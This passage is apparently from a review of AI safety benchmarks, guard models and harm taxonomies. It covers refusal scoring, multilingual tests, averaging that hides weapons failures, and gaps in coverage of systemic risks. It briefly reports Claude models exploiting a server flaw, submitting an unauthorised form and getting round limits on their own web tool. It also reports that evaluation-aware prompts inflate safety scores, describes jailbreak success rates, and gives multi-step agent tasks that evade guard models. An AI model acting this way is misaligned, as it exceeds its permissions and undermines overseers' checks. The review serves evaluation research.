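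The 22 models tested refused between 15% (DBRX Instruct) and 89% (Claude 3 Sonnet) of prompts. Developers have since replaced these models, which date from early and mid-2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o scored each answer as 0 if the model helped, 0.5 if its response was ambiguous and 1 if it refused, using separate instructions for each risk. These scores agreed well with human judgements, with a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used a single set of instructions for every category. Judge models, like guard models, seem to benefit from a definition of the specific harm.

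Zeng and colleagues also checked how many of the taxonomy's 45 mid-level categories other benchmarks covered. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. None of the three tested automated decision-making, although it appears in the EU, American and Chinese documents. The comparison favours the new benchmark because the researchers measured coverage against the taxonomy they had built it from. A benchmark meant to cover only dangerous instructions would score lower for omitting unfair market practices, even though its makers had left them out deliberately.

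Refusal is also a poor measure of compliance for some of these categories. In one prompt, a bank employee gives the model a customer's credit score, income and debts and asks whether the customer qualifies for a loan. Most models gave a decision without warning against using it in practice, which the researchers counted as a safety gap. But the EU AI Act permits AI credit scoring as a regulated high-risk use. A model that refused would get full marks on the benchmark without helping a bank that meets the Act's requirements. The researchers acknowledge that refusing in every category may not be ideal, since requirements differ between jurisdictions and uses.

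### The same list in other languages

Other developers keep one list of harms and change only the language. *SalamahBench* uses the twelve MLCommons hazards. Each of its 8,270 harmful prompts appears in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties (Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan), for a total of 49,620. Most Arabic safety tests use only the standard language, although people mainly speak and write to each other in regional varieties.

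Because every prompt exists in all six varieties, the researchers can separate the effect of dialect from the effect of subject. They define two measures:

*dialect shift = unsafe response rate in the dialect − unsafe response rate in Modern Standard Arabic*

*category deviation = change in the category's unsafe response rate − dialect shift*

The rates in the first formula are averages over all the categories. If a model's average rose from 10% in Modern Standard Arabic to 14% in Moroccan, its dialect shift would be 4 points. If its rate for privacy rose from 10% to 20%, the deviation for privacy would be 6 points. (These numbers are invented.)

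The models ranked in largely the same order across the six varieties of Arabic. But a model's result in Modern Standard Arabic didn't predict whether it would be more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. A developer could therefore choose between models by testing them in Modern Standard Arabic, but would need to test the chosen model in the dialects to find out how safe it is for most users.

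Keeping the MLCommons list doesn't fully remove the effect of other taxonomies. The researchers used a guard model to decide whether each response was unsafe, and the models they considered included Qwen3Guard, which has its own list of harms. They reduced this problem by comparing the models' judgments with human labels and choosing the most accurate set-up.

After the French version of AILuminate, MLCommons produced a trial version in Simplified Chinese. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the results for 15 anonymous systems. Both complete AI systems, which may include filters, received "Very Good". Of the 13 models without filters, one received "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair".

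These grades are too coarse to rank most of the models. "Good" means that a model gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as a reference system, which MLCommons derives from two of the safest small open models. Two models graded "Good" could therefore differ almost threefold in how many unacceptable responses they gave. The providers of three other systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

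*SalamahBench* can show whether a model that refuses to help with fraud in one variety of Arabic also refuses in another, but it can't show whether its twelve hazards are the ones that matter under Saudi rules. *BabelSafe* takes its rules from Saudi documents, but it changes the language, the rules and the test items at the same time, so any of the three could cause a low score in Arabic.

Statistical methods may help separate these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, mixes several causes of failure. Its model estimates a system's general robustness separately from the difficulty of each prompt and the difficulty of processing each language.

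### Do different benchmarks rank models alike?

If two benchmarks with different lists of harms rank models in the same order, the choice of list might not matter much to someone who only wants the safer model. The largest study of this question is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute. It collected the answers of up to 192 language models to the 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks.

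Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the students are language models, and the formula gives the chance that a model gives the response that the benchmark rewards:

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))*

The model's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. When θ equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of passing the item. On a benchmark of harmful requests, "ability" mostly means readiness to refuse.

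The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller set of underlying tendencies that could explain the scores. This part of the study used the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

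| Benchmark | What it rewards | How answers are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
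| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Appropriate handling of health requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. If a developer averaged the three scores, they would partly cancel out. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses.

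The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could arise even if they disagree about what is harmful. Their main scores come from requests that a model is supposed to refuse, so a model that refuses more of everything will do better on both, even if the two lists have no categories in common. Scores on benchmarks that contain both safe and unsafe items depend more on what each list counts as harmful, which helps explain why WildGuard scored higher than ShieldGemma on Nvidia's Aegis data but lower on OpenAI's.

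The researchers also told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this prompt was used for every item, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69. For an item with a = 1 that a model had refused half the time, that increase would raise the chance of refusal to 84%. One instruction can therefore make a model refuse more strictly and look much safer on this kind of benchmark without changing what it knows about harm.

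Benchmarks with the same purpose don't always rank models alike either. Five of the eight reward models for refusing harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench shares one with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. The scoring method may be partly responsible. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score answers by text matching, so a model with an unusual way of declining requests could lose points on both. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they say that their factor names summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated concepts.

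The number of factors is also uncertain. Some statistical criteria favoured three and others two, and the researchers are sure only that there are at least two. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data these methods were designed for. Human tests usually have thousands of test-takers, while this analysis had 134 models and about 5,000 items, so its researchers added statistical constraints to make the estimates more stable. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues also found interpretable structure in safety benchmarks, which gives the general approach some support.

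About ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model being tested, were enough to reproduce the full model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Ten questions can't test HarmBench's seven categories in any depth, but the rankings still match because models that refuse one kind of request tend to refuse others. A model's rank is therefore a poor guide to how it handles any particular category.

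The study compared chatbots, and none of its eight benchmarks came from law. *BabelSafe* allows a rough comparison for guard models. Ten of its guard models neither received the rules nor trained on the benchmark, and *BabelSafe* also tested them on six existing multilingual benchmarks with more general lists of harms. Ranking the ten by F1 on the seed queries gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their average on the older benchmarks (rank correlation about 0.9). Ranking them by F1 on the refined queries instead gives a correlation of about −0.1.

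Llama Guard 3 1B accounts for part of that drop in correlation. It flagged 47% of the unsafe refined queries and 45% of the safe ones, which is little better than guessing, yet it had the highest F1 of the ten models. Without it, the correlation is still only about 0.3, though these figures are rough because there are so few models. Replacing general categories with rules from law barely changed which guard models scored highest. Rewriting the requests in bureaucratic language changed the ranking almost completely, even though the seed and refined queries test the same legal rules.

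## How broad categories and averages hide severe misuse

Benchmark scores combine results for many kinds of harm, which can hide a severe failure in two ways. A taxonomy may put different harms in the same category, so that nobody counts them separately, or an evaluator may average the categories into a single score. Anyone with the results for each category can see failures that the average hides, but separating harms that share a category requires relabelling the items.

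### Merged categories

AILuminate has one hazard for indiscriminate weapons, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as explosives. If a chatbot refused every request about bombs but explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen, its score for the hazard would show only that it sometimes failed. Broad categories can also hide cyberattacks. Under Llama Guard's list, help with breaking into a hospital's network would probably count as a nonviolent crime, like help with shoplifting.

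Merging categories can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), Ovalle, Proud and colleagues presented Iris, an open guard model from the AI company Reflection with three separate weapons categories. They compared it with seven other models on Reflection's own test, allowing each model to flag at most 5% of the safe items. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Iris and Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, each caught.

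| Category | Harmful requests | Iris | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 130 | 81.5% | 62.3% |
| Chemical weapons | 157 | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 94 | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| All three combined | 381 | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Iris caught fewer of the chemical weapons requests than Qwen3.8-27B did, 96 compared with 103, but a single weapons category would make Iris look like the better choice for any kind of weapon. The difference of seven requests could be chance, but the 20-point gap between Iris's results for biological and chemical weapons is too large for that, and the combined figure hides it.

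*BELLS-O* has separate categories for cyberattacks and for other illegal activities such as trafficking and financial crime, with 100 requests in each. Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught 31% of the requests about illegal activities and none of those about cyberattacks. Merging the two categories would have given it a score of 15.5% and hidden the fact that it missed every cyberattack request.

The same benchmark's "harmful manipulation" category corresponds to one of the large-scale risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it also includes scams and phishing. A filter could do fairly well in this category by recognising phishing emails, even if it missed every attempt to manipulate a whole population.

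### What averaging does to a rare failure

Suppose a benchmark has twelve categories of equal size. A chatbot responds safely to 99.5% of the prompts in eleven categories and to 90% of those about weapons. Its average score is 98.7%. If weapons prompts make up only 2% of the benchmark and the evaluator averages over all prompts, the score rises to 99.3%. In both cases the chatbot fails on one weapons prompt in ten, 20 times its failure rate elsewhere.

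The calculation is simple:

*drop in the overall score = the category's share of the items × its shortfall*

The shortfall here is 9.5 points, so weapons lower the overall score by 0.8 points in the equal version, where they are a twelfth of the items, and by 0.2 points in the pooled version, where they are a fiftieth. By the same formula, if a buyer requires an overall score of 98%, the chatbot could pass with only 81.5% of its weapons responses safe in the equal version and only 24.5% in the pooled version.

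MLCommons raises a system's AILuminate grade from "Good" to "Very Good" if the system gives less than half as many violating responses as the reference system. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its responses. The chatbot in the example would receive "Good" if the categories were equal in size and "Very Good" if weapons made up 2% of the items, even though it behaves the same way in both cases.

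The top grade, "Excellent", leaves less room for this because it requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. With twelve equal hazards, a system that made no other mistakes could fail on at most 1.2% of weapons prompts. Grading each hazard separately would expose the failure in the example at any level. It still wouldn't show whether the chatbot had failed on explosives or on pathogens, since AILuminate puts both in one hazard.

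In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched another overall score, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. It combines four evaluations that use public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index is narrower than AILuminate. Artificial Analysis deliberately limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. As a result, mild categories dilute severe ones less. But the index still treats chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats as a single risk type, and offensive cyber as another.

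The index also averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving refusals more weight. One of the underlying tests, FORTRESS, from Scale AI's Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one. Scoring both stops a model from winning by refusing everything, but it also lets very different models tie. If refusals counted twice as much as answers (an invented weight), a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 96. A model that manages 96% on both would also score 96, even though it lets through four times as many harmful requests.

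The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, has separate benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse and lists each model's result on both. Each result is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards, so lower is better.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

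Attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twice as often for biological weapons as for chemical ones, whereas the two rates for Gemini 4 Neon were nearly equal. A combined weapons score would hide this difference, and a developer needs that information to decide which safeguard to strengthen. The tracker also has no catastrophic risk area for nuclear or radiological weapons. Its four areas are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

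A rate per attempt is itself an average, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some are much more skilled than others. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break various models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. All the successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants. The average success rate probably understates what a skilled and persistent attacker can do.

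Narrow failures of this kind occur in current models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in one narrow biology test when its outer biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI corrected the problem after SecureBio reported it, and it never appeared in versions with full safeguards.

### Which failures averages conceal in practice

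*BELLS-O* helps show how common the problem is among filters by listing every case in which a system's detection rate for a category was at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate on the same dataset. Of the 30 cases across its tests of requests and responses, none involves CBRN and only one involves cyberattacks. In that case, Microsoft's Azure tool caught 7% of the cyberattack requests, compared with 53% of harmful requests overall, in a single run.

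Most of the hidden failures were in milder categories. Twelve of the 30 concerned "integrity and quality", which covers plagiarism, spam and academic dishonesty, and seven concerned harmful manipulation. On average, the systems caught 90.5% of the CBRN requests, a higher share than in any other category except harm to minors. So for these filters and items, a system's average usually understated how well it detected CBRN requests.

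This is good evidence that a respectable average doesn't always hide a weapons failure. But the 20-point rule can miss complete failures. ShieldGemma 2B caught none of the cyberattack requests, yet it isn't listed for cyberattacks because its overall rate was only 18.3%. The CBRN items are also easy to recognise. The researchers restricted the dataset to unambiguous cases, and one sample is an explicit question about how to make a deadly biological weapon. A trained biologist with bad intentions would probably ask about a specific laboratory technique instead.

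### Whether finer categories catch more

Iris looks like evidence that finer categories improve detection. It reads a conversation once and gives it a score from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories. For the main comparison, it flags an item if any score reaches the cut-off. The results below compare Iris with the best other model in each of the most severe misuse categories, with every model held to the same 5% limit on false positives.

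| Category | Requests: Iris | Requests: best other | Responses: Iris | Responses: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 53.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 65.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 76.6% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| Cyber offence | 76.3% | 80.6% | 97.3% | 77.3% |

The largest gap, 34 points on responses about biological weapons, is far too big to be chance, even with only 97 items. But it doesn't show that dividing weapons into three categories made Iris better. Every rival except Qwen3Guard received Iris's 14-category policy in its prompt, so most of the models worked from the same fine-grained list. Ovalle and colleagues also built both Iris and the test. To isolate the effect of the categories, they would have needed to merge the three weapons categories, retrain Iris and test it again, but they report no such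 experiment.

The 5% limit on false positives accounts for part of Iris's lead. Reflection trained Iris to produce graded scores, but the other models mostly produce a verdict, so Ovalle and colleagues had to derive scores from the probability of each verdict. For models that reason before answering, those probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1, so raising the cut-off to reduce false positives also discards many correct flags. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of all harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%. At a 10% limit, they caught 88.6% and 87.3%. An operator who could tolerate twice as many false positives would therefore see almost no difference between the two on requests.

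*BELLS-O* and Reflection's test produced very different results for how well guard models detect dangerous weapons content. In *BELLS-O*, ShieldGemma 2B caught 58.0% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Llama Guard 4 caught 77.4% and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode caught 100%. On CBRN responses, they caught 22.0%, 95.0% and 100%, respectively. In Reflection's test, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught only 53.6% of the responses about biological weapons, tying with Shieldstral for second place behind Iris.

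| | Reflection's test | *BELLS-O* |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Biological weapons alone | CBRN together |
| Harmful items | 130 requests, 97 responses | 100 requests, 100 responses |
| Borderline items | Included | Excluded |
| Cut-off | At most 5% of safe items flagged | Each system's ordinary decision |
| Safe requests that Qwen3Guard flags by default, strict mode | 29.3% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how much the items differ. Qwen3Guard flagged none of *BELLS-O*'s 300 benign requests, which are everyday questions. It flagged 503 of Reflection's 1,716 safe requests, which include "gray area" ones.

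The published scores imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 86% of all the harmful requests in Reflection's test with its ordinary decisions, but it caught only 43% when false positives were limited to 5%. For responses, the limit reduced detection only from about 71% to 66%, so most of the gap between 100% and 53.6% on responses must come from the items and their labels.

The likely explanation is how each group wrote its responses. *BELLS-O* used an uncensored model to write the harmful answers, then had a second model paraphrase them, which removed some of the hedging and sometimes made the answers more harmful. Reflection kept partial answers as well as complete ones. A blunt set of instructions is easier for a guard model to detect than a vague answer that contains one dangerous detail.

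Neither test checked whether dangerous instructions would work. *BELLS-O* says that verifying them was beyond the team's expertise and that filters don't need to make this judgment. Omitting the check is reasonable for a test of filters, but a useless recipe for a nerve agent then counts the same as a working one.

An operator can still benefit from Iris's separate weapons categories even if they don't improve detection. Because each category has its own score, the operator can send anything with a modest biological weapons score to a human reviewer while setting a much higher cut-off for adult sexual content. Iris also tends to put weapons content in the right category. When Ovalle and colleagues counted only the score for an item's labelled category, detection of biological weapons requests stayed at 81.5%.

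A list that divides weapons finely can leave out other subjects. Iris has no category for copyright, defamation or political falsehoods. When Ovalle and colleagues tested it on ten public benchmark sets, they removed about 16% of the items because two language models both classified the original labels as conflicting with Iris's policy. They removed 100 of the 239 HarmBench requests, all of which are labeled harmful. After the removals, Iris's average F1 on requests rose from 0.82 to 0.94. Some of the gain may come from removing difficult items, but much of it probably reflects differences between Iris's list of harms and those of the benchmarks.

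### Fine categories as a plan for training data

*HaloGuard 1.0* also argues for fine categories as a way to produce synthetic training data. Its policies have 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guard models mostly have nine to 14 categories. The developers used each subcategory as an instruction for generating examples and tracked which ones they had covered. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different intention. For example, a request to culture a pathogen for an attack might be paired with a question about how hospitals detect that pathogen.

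The developers think they need this level of detail to make such closely matched pairs. This is plausible, because if a developer asks a language model for 10,000 examples of "weapons" requests, most may be about guns and bombs, and a count of examples by category would not reveal the gap. Listing radiological devices as a subcategory ensures that someone at least asks for them, but the list can't help with dangers its writers didn't think of.

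The training results don't isolate this benefit. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its smaller model, the best of any open guard model in its comparison, but that model also had unusual training data in 46 languages. The score is an average over seven benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles any one of the 2,940 subcategories. The developers attribute most of the model's apparent misses to mislabelled benchmark items, but deciding that an item is mislabelled is partly a judgement about policy.

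### The cost of dividing further

Finer categories need many more test items. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen items, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Qwen3Guard's perfect result on 100 CBRN requests is therefore compatible with missing up to 3% of similar requests. Confirming a failure rate below 0.1%, the standard for AILuminate's top grade, takes about 3,000 items with no failures. Doing this for each of twelve hazards would take about 36,000 items. Splitting indiscriminate weapons into its five parts would raise the total to about 48,000, and specialists would need to write and check many of the new items.

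With few items per category, some categories will look bad by chance. Suppose a guard model catches exactly 90% of harmful items in each of 20 categories, and an evaluator tests it on 50 items from each. There is a 70% chance that at least one category will have a measured detection rate of 82% or lower. If the evaluator reports only the worst category, they would be reporting a weakness that doesn't exist, so results for small categories need margins of error.

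Finer categories can also overlap. Iris's policy mentions toxins under both biological and chemical weapons, so a request about ricin, a poison from castor beans, could fit either. To avoid teaching their model that a fraud request can't also be an illegal activity, Ovalle and colleagues didn't mark each harmful example as negative for every category it wasn't labelled with. They gave it at most one negative label, in an unrelated category, and ignored the rest. The model still confused some neighbouring categories. It caught 86.5% of harmful sexual content requests overall but only 74.0% with the sexual content score alone, because other scores, such as the one for sex crimes, caught some of them. For the three weapons categories, this gap was at most about two percentage points.

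### Recording severity separately

Another option is to keep broad categories and record how severe each item is. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* does this for the reported incidents in its AI Incident Tracker. A language model rates each incident from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" on each of 13 types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss. A scam that costs one person ten dollars and one that bankrupts thousands can both count as financial loss but get different severity ratings. According to MIT, the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

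The tracker's scale wouldn't work unchanged for a guard model, because it measures harm that has already happened. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm, so a request for a pathogen recipe that nobody had acted on would be at the bottom of the scale. A guard model has to estimate what a text could lead to, and the tiers that Ding and colleagues wrote for FlexGuard are closer to that. The tracker's scale also rates incidents individually, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

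A severity scale can also work within a single subject. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted into three tiers. The top tier covers a few topics that SecureBio thinks AI models should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research that should be available to verified scientists, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio scores refusals of hazardous prompts separately from answers to benign ones. One Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, a change that a combined score could have hidden.

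Evaluators could also weight the average by severity. The chatbot from the earlier example has the same unweighted average as one that is safe 98.7% of the time in each of the twelve categories. But if a weapons failure counts ten times as much as any other failure, the first chatbot's total harm is almost four times the second's. The weight is hard to choose, since a request for a biological weapon could plausibly be thousands of times worse than an insult, and a large enough weight makes the overall score depend almost entirely on the weapons category.

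Severity tiers can't entirely replace finer categories, because working instructions for chemical and biological weapons would both be in the highest tier. Evaluators could instead divide only the most severe categories and leave the milder ones broad. Iris roughly does this, with three categories for weapons and one for all hate speech and harassment. *BELLS-O* rejected some older taxonomies as uneven, for example because they divided cyberattacks into several entries but grouped assault, drug offences and harassment together. Unevenness distorts an average that weights every category equally, but it isn't a problem if evaluators report each category separately.

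## Catastrophic risks that content categories do not describe

Finer categories and severity ratings help only when the harm is visible in the text. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, depends on what the system does. An agent could copy itself to another company's server with a file-transfer command that engineers use every day, and a guard model checking that command would detect no threat, insult or dangerous recipe.

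Minor versions of this problem already occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they shouldn't have, working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web tool. The cases had minimal real-world impact, and none was close to a catastrophe. But they are hard to label from text alone, because the words in a form don't show whether anyone authorised the model to submit it.

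A harmful project can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Under the rule that an item is unsafe if its severity *s* reaches a category's threshold *t*, every step may pass while the whole project fails:

*s(c, x₁) < t(c), s(c, x₂) < t(c), and so on, but s(c, all steps together) ≥ t(c)*

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks of this kind for agents that operate a computer. Each task has a harmful goal and a series of steps that individually look legitimate. The paper measured how often guard models flagged a task when they saw only the first step, and then as they saw more steps.

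| Guard model | First step only | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |

Flagging under 5% of tasks from the first step may be reasonable, because an honest engineer might give the same instruction and a model that flagged it would raise many false alarms. The results in the last column are more concerning, because by then the guard model had all the instructions and still missed most of the tasks. The smallest Qwen3Guard did about as well as the largest, so Feng and colleagues suspect that performance is limited by the training data rather than model size. However, the guard models saw only the instructions and might have done better with a record of what the agent did.

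### Separate lists for systemic risks

Regulators, research institutes and companies have written other lists for these risks. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", but it doesn't say which tests to use. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help developers comply, names four such risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, summarise them:

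- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

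Three of the four have counterparts in content lists, but the lists set much lower thresholds. For example, a chatbot that writes one phishing email violates most usage policies but does not create a systemic risk.

The Code also divides the sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings make possible), according to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025). An agent might be able to copy itself, tend to resist shutdown, and have the password to a server. Each of these matters more in combination with the others, but a benchmark of harmful requests mostly measures one propensity, the readiness to comply.

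In China, TC260 has its AI Safety Governance Framework, and research institutes have produced their own lists. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a technical report in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models in seven domains: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, self-replication, and collusion.

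AI companies track different sets of risks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under that policy in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Offensive hacking isn't one of its core threat models, which Zvi Mowshowitz called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

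Anthropic's report on misalignment argues for eight claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they have kept hidden. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, and monitoring of how staff use the models. A benchmark that counts refused prompts would do little to support any of these claims.

### Whether countries agree more on these risks

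People who work on international AI policy sometimes suggest that governments could cooperate on catastrophic risks while disagreeing about speech, and the lists give this idea some support.

| Risk | EU Code | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anthropic's core threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No |
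| Loss of control | Yes | Split into deception, self-replication and collusion | Yes, as misalignment |
| Automated AI research | As a capability, not as one of the four risks | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No |

The European and Chinese columns match closely, and neither list depends on a view about political speech. By comparison, the 2024 study of government AI documents found that the EU, China and the United States shared only ten of 45 categories.

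But short lists of broad categories overlap easily. If the researchers in 2024 had used only four categories, they would also have found far more agreement. The table compares only the names of categories, and categories with the same name differed greatly for discrimination and medical advice. Two countries could both list manipulation and disagree about whether a government's own campaign to shape public opinion counts. A better test would have people in both countries label the same records of agent behaviour using each list, then measure how often the labels matched.

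The columns also come from different kinds of organisation. The EU's list supports a law, the Shanghai list comes from a laboratory, and Anthropic's policy is a company's rather than the US government's. *ForesightSafety Bench*, a Chinese research benchmark, has six groups of content risk, such as privacy, hate and illegal use, but none is devoted to subversion or "socialist core values", which come first in China's official standard. A close match between Chinese and Western researchers' lists is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese officials would accept.

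Governments can agree that a catastrophic risk exists without agreeing on who should slow down. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting. After the meeting, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described both a shared risk and looming competition.

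### What six general benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues measured how well public benchmarks cover the Code's list. In August 2025 they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to map 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Each question could receive several labels. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

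On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These shares overlap, because one question can test both. No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Nor did any test whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

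The figure for hallucination is high partly because of the method. Most of those questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and the mapping counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations, although a wrong answer on an exam is usually a mistake rather than a fabrication.

The researchers then combined capabilities and propensities into the four systemic risks. The Code includes no method for this, so they used their own judgement.

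| Systemic risk | Questions counted towards it | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 on offensive cyber |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | None on evading oversight |

Harmful manipulation looks well covered only because the researchers counted every question about hallucination and bias as a question about manipulation. Loss of control is even worse covered than its 0.4% share suggests. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which don't test whether a model would resist being shut down.

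The finding of zero is believable, since a school exam or a test of social stereotypes is unlikely to include questions about self-replication. The check on the language model adds little here, because the 597 sampled questions probably contained no examples of these capabilities for it to identify.

The main limit is the choice of benchmarks. The six are MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, the bias test BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam. They test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, and none is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio's tests of biological risk, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They also left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although a model that automates AI research would need to write code. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential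 evaluations from specialists such as METR and Apollo.

The study is therefore good evidence that high scores on familiar public benchmarks provide almost no information about loss of control, but it doesn't show that nobody was testing for it.

### Tests built since

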